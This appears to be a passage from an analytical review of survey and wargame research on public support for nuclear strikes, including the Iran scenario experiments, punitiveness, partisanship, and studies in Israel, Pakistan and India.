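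The scenarios also differ. In the 2015 scenario, 10,000 Americans had already died in the invasion, which could have made respondents angrier or more anxious to end the war. Each 2024 figure comes from about 200 people and has a margin of error of about 7 points. Comparing the 2015 approval figures of 59% to 60% with the 2024 results, which measure preference, would make the drop look much bigger than it was.

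### Is the rule against killing civilians weak?

Sagan and Valentino attribute their results to respondents' weak commitment to noncombatant immunity. Their best evidence is the version of the experiment with conventional bombs. If people had held back mainly because of the nuclear weapon, approval should have been much higher for conventional bombs that killed the same number of civilians, but it was about 60% in both versions. Most respondents did not strongly object to either the weapon or the deliberate killing of 100,000 civilians.

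The 2024 data are consistent with a more divided public. About 70% of all choices were for the ground war, and many people who made that choice explained it in terms of noncombatant immunity, writing that soldiers, unlike civilians, had accepted the risks of combat.

A statistical model that groups texts by shared words sorted about 2,400 respondents' written explanations by main theme. In 23%, the main theme was that killing innocent people is wrong, and 94% of the people who wrote these chose the ground war. In another 23%, it was that one nuclear attack would invite others. Nearly all of these people also chose the ground war, but for a reason that has little to do with Iranian civilians. In 14%, the main theme was that American lives are worth more, and only 6% of that group chose the ground war.

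People wrote these explanations after choosing, so some are probably justifications rather than their actual reasons. The explanations still suggest that noncombatant immunity is a firm rule for perhaps a quarter to a third of the sample, and one consideration among several for many others.

Supporters of a strike and supporters of a ground war differed far more in the weight they gave to soldiers than in whether they thought about civilians. After their final choice, respondents rated how much various considerations had mattered to them. In the group that first saw the smaller strike, 96% of those who chose it both times rated saving American troops as moderately or very important, compared with 46% of those who chose the ground war both times. The difficulty of grasping the reality of killing so many Iranians received the same ratings from 66% and 74%, respectively. The question about civilians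 was vaguely worded, though, and someone could rate that difficulty as important without feeling much sympathy.

### Psychic numbing

Slovic has long argued that people's distress does not rise in proportion to the number of deaths, so a million deaths feel little worse than a thousand. He calls this psychic numbing. The idea draws on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's 1979 model of risky choice, in which each additional loss hurts less than the one before.

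One can write the felt badness of *n* deaths as

*v*(*n*) = *n*^β, with β between 0 and 1.

If β were 1, twenty times as many deaths would feel twenty times as bad. If β were 0.5, a value chosen here only to make the arithmetic easy, 100,000 deaths would have a felt badness of about 316 (the square root of 100,000) and 2 million deaths about 1,414, so the larger strike would feel only about 4.5 times as bad.

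The same formula makes a less obvious prediction. Saving 8,000 soldiers should feel more valuable when it brings deaths down to zero than when it brings them from 20,000 to 12,000:

√8,000 − √0 ≈ 89

√20,000 − √12,000 ≈ 141 − 110 ≈ 32

To test this, the researchers added two versions of the story in which the strike would reduce American deaths from 20,000 to 12,000, and compared them with the versions in which it reduced deaths from 8,000 to zero. Support was higher when the strike brought deaths to zero. The researchers estimated a 97.5% probability that this difference is real for the smaller strike and an 85% probability for the larger one.

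The prediction came true, but there is another explanation. A nuclear strike is not very effective if 12,000 more Americans die after it. Respondents who were not numb to the number of lives could still reasonably see it as a worse plan, or suspect that it would not end the war. The test cannot separate these explanations.

In the table of results, averaged over all six levels of troop deaths, 31.6% of respondents chose the strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, and 27.6% chose the one that would kill 2 million. Support was only 4 points lower when the death toll was twenty times higher. Many people were probably numb to the difference, but numbness can't be the whole explanation. People who refuse to bomb any city will reject the strike at either death toll, and people who want to destroy Iran will support it at either, so the number matters only to those in between.

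Numbing also cannot explain why anyone prefers the strike. Someone equally numbed to all deaths would still find 100,000 deaths worse than 20,000. To prefer the strike, they would also have to value American lives more than Iranian ones. The researchers account for this with in-group bias, which is at least as important to their explanation as numbing.

### The effect of a worse option

If large numbers are hard to judge alone, they should be easier to judge side by side. The researchers tested this with their second question, which offered all respondents both strikes alongside the ground war.

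| | First saw the strike killing 100,000 | First saw the strike killing 2 million |
|---|---|---|
| First choice: any nuclear strike | 31.6% | 27.6% |
| Second choice: strike killing 100,000 | 28.2% | 34.9% |
| Second choice: strike killing 2 million | 4.0% | 5.1% |
| Second choice: any nuclear strike | 32.2% | 40.0% |

Among people who had first seen only the larger strike, total support for using nuclear weapons rose from 27.6% to 40.0% when the smaller strike was added as an option. Of the 338 who had been willing to kill 2 million people, 259 switched to the smaller strike. Another 169 people who had originally chosen the ground war also switched to it. One of them wrote "I hate that I'm thinking this way" and called the smaller strike "kind of like a bargain".

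The researchers attribute this to comparative evaluation, in which an option looks acceptable because it is compared with something worse. But some of the rise can be explained without this effect. If someone consistently believes that killing 100,000 civilians to save the troops is acceptable but killing 2 million is not, they would choose the ground war at first and the smaller strike once it became available.

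The other half of the sample gives an estimate of how many people were like this. When the smaller strike was the only nuclear option, 31.6% chose it. If views were fixed, roughly the same share of the second group should have supported a strike once the smaller one was on offer, which would account for about 4 points of the 12-point rise. Fixed views don't explain the remaining 8 points or so, which have a margin of error of about 4 points. Those respondents seem to have judged the smaller strike more leniently because they had started from the larger one.

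The effect did not appear the other way around. The researchers had expected adding the larger strike to make the smaller one more attractive to people who had already seen it, as in the decoy effect in marketing, where a clearly inferior product helps to sell the one next to it. Total support for a strike barely moved, from 31.6% to 32.2%. Thirty-nine people switched from the ground war to the smaller strike, 36 went from the smaller strike back to the ground war, and 45 moved up to the strike that would kill 2 million. Some of those who went back wrote that seeing both death tolls made them think again about the civilians.

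This failed prediction makes it unlikely that people simply become more willing to use nuclear weapons when asked a second time, because the group that first saw the smaller strike also answered twice. It also suggests that the order of the options matters. A terrible plan raised support for a smaller strike when people had spent some time considering the terrible plan first, but mostly did not when it was presented later.

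The researchers give comparison more importance than this evidence supports. They asked people how important it was to them that killing 100,000 Iranians is "somehow better in comparison to killing 2 million", and found that those who rated it as moderately or very important were on average 46 points more likely to support the smaller strike. But they asked this after people had chosen a strike, and those who had just chosen the smaller one had good reason to say that its smaller size mattered. The 46-point gap therefore doesn't measure the effect of making a comparison.

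The practical worry remains even with the smaller estimate. A president in a crisis would probably see a list of strikes of different sizes, and whoever writes it could make a nuclear strike look moderate by including a more destructive one. The researchers recommend that every list include a serious non-nuclear option.

### Punitiveness

Some respondents wanted Iran to suffer. Slovic and his colleagues had already found signs of this in a 2020 study, *Virtuous Violence from the War Room to Death Row*. Americans who supported harsh policies at home, such as the death penalty and strict treatment of immigrants, were much more likely to support a nuclear strike on Iran. They tended to think the victims deserved blame and that harming them was right, and they felt distant from the people the bomb would kill. The phrase "virtuous violence" comes from anthropologist Alan Fiske and psychologist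 Tage Rai, who argue that people often commit violence because they believe morality requires it.

The 2024 survey measured punitiveness with eight questions about the death penalty, belief in Hell, whether the country needs "a mighty leader" to destroy sinfulness, Confederate monuments, whether some people deserve to suffer, abortion, gun ownership and the southern border. Respondents received a point for each punitive answer. The researchers classed scores of 0 or 1 as low, 2 to 4 as medium and 5 to 8 as high, which divided the sample into rough thirds.

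Support for the smaller strike was about 10% in the low-punitiveness group, 35% in the medium group and 47% in the high group. For the larger strike, the figures were 8%, 28% and 43%. When only 100 soldiers were at risk, more than 40% of the high group still chose a strike, whichever death toll they had read.

Revenge against Iran cannot be the only motive of highly punitive people, because their support for a strike depended heavily on how many soldiers were at risk. Fewer than 20% of them chose either strike in the version that did not mention troop deaths, but 65% chose the smaller strike when 40,000 soldiers were at risk. The researchers ran the version without troop deaths later than the others, but support among highly punitive people also rose with the number of soldiers at risk across the versions that ran together.

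Revenge is a clearer motive among the 112 people, about 5% of the sample, who chose the larger strike over the smaller one. Both strikes would save the same number of soldiers, but the larger one would kill 1.9 million more Iranians. Among people shown the smaller strike first, the 45 who switched from it to the larger one had the highest rate of agreement with each item on the punitiveness scale. Of these 45, 47% said that some people deserve to suffer, compared with 18% of those who stayed with the ground war. Several people who chose the larger strike wrote that no Iranian was innocent.

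Punitiveness therefore predicts who will support a strike, and it may explain the most extreme choices almost entirely. Showing that it causes the other choices is harder, because nobody can randomly assign people to be punitive and the scale used to measure punitiveness also captures several other things. The researchers acknowledge that it overlaps with authoritarianism and traditional morality. Opinions on guns, abortion and Confederate monuments also largely reflect which party an American votes for.

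### Party and gender

Republicans have been considerably more willing than Democrats to use nuclear weapons in every study of this scenario with American respondents. In 2024 the gap was about 23 points for the smaller strike and 21 for the larger. The researchers argue that most of it comes from punitiveness. They compared Democrats and Republicans who had similar scores, with these results for the smaller strike:

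| Punitiveness | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 9.9% (of 353) | 23.1% (of 13) |
| Medium | 33.3% (of 204) | 37.8% (of 180) |
| High | 46.7% (of 45) | 46.9% (of 382) |
| All | 20.6% (of 602) | 43.5% (of 575) |

The gap almost disappears within the medium and high groups. The low group contains only 13 Republicans, three of whom chose the strike, which is too small a sample for its gap to be meaningful.

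The researchers' conclusion that the difference between the parties is psychological rather than political goes too far. Half of the scale's questions are about issues on which the parties disagree, so people with the same score will tend to have similar politics, and comparing them removes much of the difference between Democrats and Republicans. The items closest to pure punishment do partly support the conclusion. Among those who saw the larger strike first, 80% of the people who went from it to the smaller one favored the death penalty, compared with 43% of those who stayed with the ground war. A scale of only such items would be a fairer test.

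Sagan and Valentino surprised many people when they first reported that women were at least as hawkish as men in this scenario. In 2024, women were more willing than men to support a nuclear strike in all ten versions that mentioned a number of troop deaths. Across those versions, about 39% of women and 28% of men chose a nuclear strike. Women's support jumped when troop deaths reached 8,000, while men's jumped at 20,000.

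The researchers guessed that women were reacting more strongly to the danger to American soldiers. They wrote the version without troop deaths partly to test this, and predicted that the gap would close. It did, with about 13% of women and 16% of men choosing a strike. They describe this as a reversal in which men become more hawkish, but a 3-point difference between groups of 215 could easily be chance. A safer conclusion is that the gap disappears when the scenario leaves out troop deaths.

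Women who supported the strike also did so less strongly. In every version, more women than men had only a slight preference for it. Among people who saw the larger strike first, 9% of men and 6% of women strongly preferred it. If the researchers are right about the motive, these women disliked both options and chose the one that brought the soldiers home.

### The real war with Iran

No known poll from the war that began in February 2026 asked Americans directly whether they would support a nuclear strike on Iran, so the war provides only indirect evidence for checking these findings.

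In AP-NORC's *Trust in Trump's decision making on the use of military force overseas* (2026), conducted just before the war, 92% of Democrats, 65% of independents and 20% of Republicans said they had little or no trust in the president to make the right decisions about using nuclear weapons. This measures confidence in one president more than attitudes to the weapon. It suggests that many people who might approve of a strike ordered by an unnamed president in a survey scenario would hesitate if Donald Trump ordered it, and that many Republicans would not hesitate.

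Other wartime polls found that Americans worried about military casualties and opposed a ground war. Pew Research Center's *Gas Prices Are Americans' Top Concern in Iran War* (2026) found in late March that 59% were extremely or very concerned about large numbers of US military casualties. AP-NORC's *Most say the United States' recent military actions against Iran have gone too far* found that 62% opposed sending troops into Iran, and YouGov (2026) also found majority opposition in early April. Most of the public therefore opposed starting the kind of invasion that the experiments describe as already under way.

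*War with No Rally-Round-the-Flag* (Ramsay and Gallagher 2026) reviews polls from the first two months of the war. In one of them, a Reuters/Ipsos survey in mid-March, 66% wanted the United States to end its involvement quickly even if it did not achieve all its goals, while 27% wanted to pursue all the goals for as long as necessary. This result resembles the answers Carpenter and Montgomery got when they let people respond in their own words.

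The real war differs from the survey's scenario in ways that should lower support for a strike. In the scenario, Iran sinks an American ship and Congress unanimously declares war, but in the real war the United States and Israel attacked first. About a week later, 59% of voters in a Quinnipiac poll said Iran had not posed an imminent military threat, and the same share said Trump should have asked Congress for approval before attacking. Supporters of the strike in 2015 justified it largely by saying that Iran had started the war, which far fewer people could have said in 2026.

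Some of the willingness to harm Iran's leaders did carry over. Ramsay and Gallagher report that 48% of the voters in the Quinnipiac poll thought the killings of Khamenei and more than 40 other Iranian leaders were justified, and 43% thought they were not. This was one of the few questions on which supporters of the war outnumbered opponents. But the question was about leaders, so it doesn't show how those voters would have felt about killing civilians in Mashhad.

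## What changes people's answers

In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, support for the smaller strike on Iran ranged from 14% to 50% depending on how many American soldiers were at risk. Other researchers kept the war scenario the same and varied what respondents knew about the weapon, which politician endorsed using it, or whether anyone argued against it. A description of what the weapon does to people cut approval of a nuclear strike almost in half, while a party leader's endorsement made no measurable difference. Answers also depend on which question the researcher asks.

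### Preferring a strike and approving of one

The gap between preferring a nuclear strike and approving of one can be even wider than in the Al Qaeda experiment. In a 2018 YouGov survey, Lisa Langdon Koch and Matthew Wells told Americans that an enemy country was trying to develop nuclear weapons that could someday threaten the United States, and that the US military could destroy the facility with either nuclear or conventional weapons. They report that 22% would choose the nuclear strike, but 67% would approve if the president chose it (Koch and Wells 2019, *Do Americans Support Using Nuclear Weapons Because They Don’t Understand the Consequences?*).

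The table compares this with the Al Qaeda and Iran experiments. The preference figures for Iran come from Scientific American.

| Scenario | Would choose the nuclear strike | Would approve of it | Approve, among those who would not choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, 100,000 civilians killed | 56% | 59% | 7% |
| Iran, 2 million civilians killed | 48% | 59% | 21% |
| Al Qaeda, both strikes equally effective | 19% | about 50% | 38% |
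| Al Qaeda, nuclear strike twice as effective | 51% | 77% | 53% |
| Enemy weapons facility, harm not described | 22% | 67% | 58% |
| Enemy weapons facility, harm to civilians described | 14% | 35% | 24% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. In the fifth row, 67% approve of the strike and 22% would choose it, so 45% approve without choosing it. That is 58% of the 78% who would not choose it. This assumes that everyone who would choose the strike also approves of it. If some don't, the figures in the last column should be higher.

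Part of the gap between preferring a nuclear strike and approving of one arises because the two questions involve different comparisons. Respondents choose the nuclear strike if they think it is better than the conventional option, but approve of it if they think it is better than the least they would accept from a president. Someone who thinks the conventional strike somewhat better and the nuclear strike tolerable will therefore reject the nuclear strike on the first question and back it on the second, without contradiction.

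People may also be rallying behind the president in a crisis. *Awareness of the Specific Harm Caused by Nuclear Weapons Reduces Americans’ Support* (2022), Peace Science Digest's summary of the journal article that Koch and Wells later published, gives this explanation. That probably happens, but a general habit of backing the president would not produce 7% in one scenario and 58% in another. The alternatives offered in each scenario explain more of the difference. In the Iran story, rejecting the strike means accepting 20,000 more American deaths, so those who reject it tend to be firm opponents. In the weapons facility story, rejecting it means giving up little, and many who do so have only a mild preference against it.

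A president considering a strike has more reason to care about approval than preference. American law gives the president sole authority to order nuclear use, so the public would normally react to a decision rather than take part in it. Preference is the better measure of whether the public would demand a strike the president did not want. In Koch and Wells's scenario, about a fifth of Americans might have demanded such a strike, while two-thirds would have gone along with a strike.

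### Describing the harm

When people approve of nuclear use in a survey, they are giving a first reaction, before seeing pictures of the victims. Koch and Wells tested how people respond when they know more about the weapons' effects. One group read only the basic story, another also read what the weapons would do to buildings and the surrounding environment, and a third read what they would do to civilians. The descriptions covered both conventional and nuclear weapons.

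Among people who read about the harm to civilians, preference for the nuclear strike fell from 22% to 14%, and approval fell from 67% to 35%. The share of all respondents who would back a strike they had not chosen, which is approval minus preference, fell from 45% to 21%. That drop accounts for 24 of the 32 points by which approval fell, so the descriptions mostly changed the answers of people who would otherwise have gone along with the president.

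Some respondents had a mistaken idea of what nuclear weapons do. One chose the nuclear strike so that people would not linger, as they might after a cruise missile attack. Koch and Wells point out that survivors of a nuclear explosion suffer terrible burns, and that radiation harms them long after the war. General Leslie Groves, who had run the project to build the bomb, made a similar claim to the respondent's in November 1945, when he told a Senate committee that radiation was a pleasant way to die. The high approval in Gallup's August 1945 poll came before most Americans knew much about the injuries.

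People who read about the civilians felt more sympathy for them and were less likely to hold them responsible for their government's actions. Most supporters of the Iran strike had expressed this kind of blame. According to Peace Science Digest, respondents also seem to have thought about what such a strike would do to themselves and their own country.

In a second experiment, Koch and Wells told people how likely the enemy was to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Support also fell when the risk of retaliation was explicit. They concluded that Americans have a tradition of non-use more than a taboo, and that this tradition is fragile because many people support a nuclear strike until they learn what it would do.

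The 32-point drop might not carry over to a real crisis. Respondents answered soon after reading about the injuries, when the effect should be strongest, and some may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. They also saw no argument for the strike, whereas a president who had just ordered one would be on television explaining why it was necessary. On the other hand, pictures from a destroyed city would probably affect people more than a written description.

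### Arguments that meet a reply

*Atomic Arguments and Counter-Arguments* (Sagan and Valentino, 2025) addressed the lack of opposing arguments by letting respondents hear both sides. In a hypothetical case, 50% of people support a strike, a message about international law lowers support to 42%, and a general's reply raises it back to 49%. An experiment without the reply would show an 8-point drop, but only 1 point of that drop would remain after a public debate.

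Sagan and Valentino argue that a message against nuclear use needs novelty, salience and resilience. It has to tell people something they have not already taken into account, concern something they care about, and keep working when they also hear a strong argument on the other side.

Researchers tested messages about the legality of nuclear use, the military effectiveness of nuclear weapons, and the precedent a strike would set. According to CISAC, legal and moral arguments had much less effect than the warning about precedent, which was the only message that still had an effect after respondents saw a counterargument.

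The usual arguments for a nuclear strike may not answer the warning that it could lead to a later nuclear attack on Americans. A general can say that the bomb would save American soldiers and end the war, and both claims can be true without making such an attack any less likely. A legal objection is easier to overcome, because someone who thinks the strike would save thousands of lives can decide that this justifies breaking the law.

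The warning about precedent presumably worked because it was new to many supporters, who had been thinking about the war in the story and not about future wars. Opponents in the Al Qaeda experiment had already named precedent as their main concern, but they were not the people Sagan and Valentino needed to persuade.

People with military training already seem to know the argument against using nuclear weapons. UMass Amherst asked the general public and a sample of active-duty personnel and veterans for the most important reasons never to use them. Both groups most often named environmental catastrophe and the indiscriminate effects on civilians. The military-trained group was more likely to mention nuclear retaliation against Americans and damage to the norm of non-use, while the general public worried more about mass starvation, fire and radiation. In Koch and Wells's experiments, respondents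 with military experience supported conventional strikes more than other respondents did, and nuclear strikes less.

The message experiments suggest some caution about the reasons people give when asked. Harm to civilians was among the most common reasons, yet moral arguments had little effect in Sagan and Valentino's study. This may be because most people already know that nuclear weapons kill civilians. Koch and Wells got a much larger effect by describing the injuries in detail, which many respondents had not pictured.

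### Cues from party leaders

People often adopt the positions of politicians they support without needing much argument. If nuclear attitudes are as weakly held as the Al Qaeda and Iran experiments suggest, a party leader who favored nuclear use should be able to change them. In *The Trump Taboo Test*, Gelpi and Assaf tested this on 1,567 American adults, split equally among Democrats, Republicans and independents, in the week before the 2016 presidential election.

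Each person read one news story in which a Republican candidate took a position on nuclear weapons. In the first version, the candidate criticized the Iran nuclear deal, an ordinary Republican position at the time. In the second, he supported other countries getting their own nuclear weapons, and in the third, he was open to using them against the terrorist group ISIS. The quotations came from Donald Trump's statements, but half of the stories attributed them to Paul Evans, an invented candidate for the Senate. The speaker's identity made no significant difference, so Gelpi and Assaf combined the two groups.

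Reading criticism of the Iran deal made Republicans more likely to think the deal made the world less safe. After reading it, 78% thought so, compared with 63% and 57% of Republicans who had read the other two stories. Reading a Republican's case for a nuclear strike on ISIS did not increase Republicans' support for one, which was 43% after that story and 44% after a story about the Iran deal. Support for nuclear first use in principle fell by 8 points, from 40%, though a drop of that size could be chance.

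Gelpi and Assaf conclude that Americans who support the norm against first use have internalized it. Their result does show that these Americans follow party leaders less readily on nuclear use than on other questions. But each comparison among Republicans involved about 170 people per group, with a margin of error of about 10 points, so the study could have missed a smaller effect. Many respondents had also heard months of news about Trump's nuclear statements, so anyone he could persuade may already have changed their mind, whichever story they read.

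The one sign of a change in opinion came from Republicans who read the case for letting other countries have nuclear weapons. They were no more likely to oppose the goal of eliminating nuclear weapons, but the share who rated preventing their spread as "very important" dropped from 77% to 57%. People may still agree with a principle but care less about it, which is harder to see when a survey measures only agreement.

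A candidate who talks about using a nuclear weapon also differs from a president who has used one. Koch and Wells did their surveys when Trump was president and found that Republicans were more likely than others to support the president's decision. The design cannot show whether this was loyalty to a president of their own party or the greater willingness to use nuclear weapons that Republicans have shown in other experiments.

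### Answering a story at home

None of these respondents was under attack, and their answers had no consequences. Gelpi and Assaf think this could distort answers in either direction. Breaking a norm in an imaginary war may feel like "a safe and purely expressive act", so people may back away from doing it when the possibility is real. Or a real war may create pressures that the story leaves out, making the norm seem less relevant.

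Feelings are an obvious thing to measure in this research, but researchers have rarely measured them well. In *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons*, Kause, Fischer and colleagues (2026) reviewed 256 articles published since 1987. Only eight (3%) measured feelings with validated scales, which are sets of questions already checked for accuracy. About a fifth used samples representative of the general population. Only four studies were preregistered, meaning the researchers published their analysis plan before collecting data. The review covers topics from children's fear of nuclear war to opinions on disarmament, so experiments on nuclear use may do better than these averages.

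Sharon Weiner and Moritz Kütt built *The Nuclear Biscuit*, a virtual reality simulation, to try to recreate some of the pressure that surveys lack. Participants act as the US president during an incoming nuclear attack. Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security describes sessions in late 2021 with Princeton students and policy professionals from Washington. Weiner and Kütt concluded that a president in this position might well fail to weigh costs and benefits the way nuclear policy assumes. Kütt told The Guardian that most people picked an escalatory option and very few decided not to respond, according to Virtual Uncle's *You have full control of the United States’ arsenal of nuclear weaponry*.

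The simulation results fit the idea that calm respondents understate how aggressively people would act under threat. But testing this with an immersive simulation requires a similar group to read the same scenario on paper. The simulation participants were also responding to an attack, while most of the survey respondents were deciding whether to strike first.

### A survey and a wargame compared

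Reddie and Goldblum (2023), in *Evidence of the unthinkable*, made a similar comparison to study a different question, whether countries with smaller, more specialized nuclear weapons are more likely to use them. They called these weapons "tailored" and included two types, accurate low-yield weapons and weapons that disable equipment with an electromagnetic pulse.

One half of the study used an online wargame called SIGNAL, in which three players run imaginary countries named Green, Purple and Orange on a map of hexagons. Players score points over five rounds by building towns and bases, collecting resources and holding territory. In each round they signal what they might do, then act. Green and Purple have nuclear weapons and Orange does not. A high-yield weapon permanently destroys six hexagons and a low-yield one destroys one. In 209 games, Green and Purple had only high-yield nuclear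 weapons, and in another 216 they also had low-yield ones.

The other half was a survey of 208 people, who advised the leader of a country on three similar problems: an adversary's planned military base nearby, a cyberattack from an unknown source, and a nuclear threat. Both sides had either high-yield weapons alone or tailored ones as well. Respondents could recommend as many actions as they liked and then ranked them.

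Reddie and Goldblum analyzed both halves with logistic regression, a method that estimates the log-odds *ℓ* of an event. The probability is then

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*ℓ*)).

When only high-yield weapons were available, *ℓ* was −0.722, which gives a 33% chance that a survey respondent would recommend nuclear use. Tailored weapons raised *ℓ* by 1.316 to 0.594, and the chance to 64%. This table shows the same calculation for the other models.

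| Outcome | High-yield weapons only | Tailored weapons added |
|---|---|---|
| Game: someone uses a nuclear weapon | 73% | 73% |
| Game, leaving out the last round | 61% | 66% |
| Survey: recommends any nuclear use | 33% | 64% |
| Survey: recommends high-yield use | 33% | 20% |
| Survey: ranks nuclear use first | 9% | 15% |

Tailored weapons nearly doubled the likelihood of nuclear use in the survey but made no detectable difference in the game, even when the last round, in which players have no reprisal to fear, is excluded. The gap between the two results is too large to be due to chance. Tailored weapons multiplied the odds of nuclear use by 2.1 to 6.6 in the survey and by 0.7 to 1.6 in the game (95% confidence intervals).

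The survey and game results agree better on substitution, the use of smaller weapons in place of bigger ones. High-yield use fell in both when people had smaller weapons, although the fall in the game was small enough to be chance. Substitution can explain only part of the survey result. The share recommending high-yield weapons fell by 13 points while the share recommending any nuclear weapon rose by 31, so many people who would otherwise have recommended no nuclear weapon recommended a small one.

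The survey's format probably produced some of this. Respondents who can tick any number of boxes are more likely to tick a nuclear option when the list contains more nuclear options. When Reddie and Goldblum counted only each person's first-ranked action, the figure rose from 9% to 15%, which is not a statistically significant increase. In the game, using a weapon took one of a player's limited tokens and exposed the player to reprisals.

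The treatment effect did not carry over between the survey and the SIGNAL game, which is a more serious problem for surveys than a difference in levels of nuclear use would be. The game's results on gender also do not match those of the Iran experiments: women were less likely than men to use nuclear weapons first in SIGNAL, where there were no American soldiers to rescue.

The SIGNAL game is also an imperfect benchmark for the survey. Somebody used a nuclear weapon in almost three-quarters of games, so moral restraint had little effect. Reddie and Goldblum named the countries after colors to keep players from thinking about real ones, and the weapons destroyed only hexagons. Because nuclear use was already so common, the new weapons also had less room to increase it. SIGNAL includes the risk of retaliation, which surveys usually leave out, but it probably evokes no more fear or guilt than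 a board game.

### Which way the errors run

Several features of these surveys make support for nuclear use look higher than it otherwise would. Respondents rarely read about the injuries or the risk of retaliation, and Koch and Wells showed that information about either lowers support. Most scenarios offer only military options, although Carpenter and Montgomery found that many people would rather negotiate or withdraw. Offering more nuclear options can raise support, as in Reddie and Goldblum's survey, and so can listing a more destructive strike beside a smaller one.

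Low interest in the subject may also raise support for using nuclear weapons. Logan (2025), in *Elite–Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons*, found that members of the public who know more about nuclear weapons, or who care more about the issue, are less likely to support using them. Americans would learn a lot about nuclear weapons very quickly in a real crisis, but this finding does not prove that learning would lower their support, because people who already follow the subject may differ in other ways.

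Other features should make measured support too low. Respondents have not watched their own soldiers die or heard a president they trust explain why only a nuclear strike can save the rest. Some may also be embarrassed to say they would bomb a city, though this is easier to admit on an online form than to an interviewer.

Researchers have much more often measured errors that inflate support than errors that reduce it. For first use, the surveys therefore probably overstate the support a nuclear strike would keep once its effects were known, and they may understate its support on the first day. Retaliation could be different, because a nuclear attack on one's own country would cause far more anger than a survey's story about a distant war.

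## Publics outside the United States

Nearly all the experiments on first use described above had American respondents, but Americans look fairly typical when researchers put similar questions to people in other countries. Some scholars have argued that other Western publics have absorbed the nuclear taboo and the rule against killing civilians more fully than Americans have, because the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki and has since fought many distant wars.

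### Four democracies

Dill, Sagan and Valentino, in *Kettles of Hawks* (2022), ran the same survey experiment in the United States, Britain, France and Israel. As in the Al Qaeda experiment, they asked respondents whether to attack a terrorist base with a nuclear or a conventional weapon. They compared reactions when the nuclear strike was more effective and when it killed more civilians as a side effect.

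In Israel, France, the United States and Britain, a majority or near majority would support a nuclear strike when it was more effective than the conventional options, and support fell as civilian deaths rose. Israelis were the most willing to use nuclear weapons, the French and the Americans were about equally willing, and the British were consistently the least willing to use them or target civilians.

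More Britons supported a nuclear strike when it was more effective, which suggests that few of them hold a strict taboo. They seem to have the same ordinary aversion as Americans, but a stronger one, so the typical Briton would give up more chance of success to avoid a nuclear strike than the typical Israeli would.

Within each country, people were more likely to support a strike if they valued compatriots' lives above foreigners' or wanted to see wrongdoers punished. This second trait, retributiveness, resembles the punitiveness that predicted support for bombing Iran.

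Inkstick's *Israel and the Nuclear Norm* reports openness to nuclear use in an Israeli sample that included Arab citizens, who tend to be more reluctant to use force than Jewish citizens. A separate experiment on protecting soldiers found that Israelis were significantly more likely than Americans or Britons to put their own troops' safety above foreign civilians' lives. They were also more nationalistic and less likely to think their soldiers had agreed to risk their lives, which makes sense in a country with conscription.

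A terrorist group cannot retaliate with nuclear weapons, and people have been much less willing to use them in studies where the enemy has them too. Lauren Sukin found that most Americans and most South Koreans opposed using nuclear weapons first against Russia or North Korea, even after those countries had threatened to use theirs. The result from the four democracies is therefore good evidence against a strict taboo, but a poor guide to public opinion in a war between nuclear powers.

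According to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *China's Nuclear Taboo Isn't as Strong as It Seems*, research casts doubt on the view, still held by many people, that the taboo is strongest in China. In Lawfare (2024), the political scientist Joshua Schwartz includes China with the four democracies as places where a majority or near majority would support nuclear use by their own government.

### Pakistan and India

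War between nuclear powers is a real possibility in South Asia. Pakistan and India both claim Kashmir, and in February 2019 India bombed a site inside Pakistan after a militant attack on Indian forces. Pakistan has the weaker conventional army and has invested in small battlefield nuclear weapons. Its officials argue that threatening to use a small weapon is more believable than threatening to destroy a city, so it should deter India better.

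In early 2023, researchers presented the same fictional crisis to 2,000 adults in Pakistan and 4,155 in India, in an experiment published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in 2026. In the scenario, the neighboring country attacks a military base in Kashmir, the respondent's army fights back, and the neighbor then strikes another base in a rural part of the respondent's own homeland. Some respondents heard that this second strike was conventional, and others that it was a low-yield nuclear strike, meaning a relatively small explosion. The number of deaths was the same in both versions.

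Respondents then chose how their country should reply. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three sets of options:

- a conventional or a low-yield nuclear strike, with equal casualties
- the same two strikes, or a high-yield nuclear strike that would kill and injure several times as many people
- the same three strikes, with a description of what each would do to people and the environment

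Given only two options, 59.2% of Indians and 60.9% of Pakistanis preferred the nuclear strike to a conventional one that would kill just as many people, contrary to the study's hypothesis. In the Al Qaeda experiment, only 19% of Americans preferred the nuclear strike when a conventional one would work equally well. But the Indians and Pakistanis were responding to a scenario in which a rival state attacked their own soil, and about half of them were told that the rival had used a nuclear weapon.

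The replies of people who had three options are more informative, because the researchers report them separately for each kind of attack.

| Respondents | Attack in the story | Conventional reply | Low-yield nuclear reply | High-yield nuclear reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | conventional | 51% | 38% | 12% |
| Pakistan | low-yield nuclear | 24% | 45% | 31% |
| India | either | about 30% | about 40% | 28–32% |

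These estimates come from a statistical model that adjusts for age, gender and education. The Indian figure for a conventional reply is the remainder after subtracting the other two figures.

After a hypothetical conventional attack, about half of Pakistani respondents and about 70% of Indian respondents chose to use nuclear weapons first. When the attack was nuclear, the share choosing to use nuclear weapons rose to 76% in Pakistan but barely changed in India, so the two publics differed much less over nuclear retaliation than over first use.

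The researchers suggest that Indians may think of Pakistan mainly as a conventional power, while Pakistanis may expect India to strike with its nuclear arsenal. Their evidence is that, when asked afterwards which weapon the attacker had used, Pakistanis were far more likely to answer correctly if it was nuclear, and Indians were more likely to answer correctly if it was conventional. Many respondents seem to have answered with the weapon they expected.

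This also makes the Pakistani result harder to interpret. The main analysis includes only people who remembered the weapon correctly. Suppose some Pakistanis assume that any Indian attack will be nuclear, even when told it is conventional. The analysis would exclude them from the conventional-attack group for answering wrongly, but keep them in the nuclear-attack group. If they are also more willing to use nuclear weapons, excluding them from only one group explains some of the increase from about 50% to 76%. The main findings held when the researchers included everyone, so the direction of the effect is fairly safe, but its size is less certain.

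The experiment also offered only military strikes, with no option to negotiate, appeal to other countries or do nothing, so it can't show how many people wanted to strike back at all. Offering two nuclear options and only one conventional option may have raised the share of people who chose a nuclear strike, as a longer list of nuclear options did in Reddie and Goldblum's survey. In a Gallup Pakistan poll taken soon after the February 2019 crisis, a majority of Pakistanis opposed using nuclear weapons first against India.

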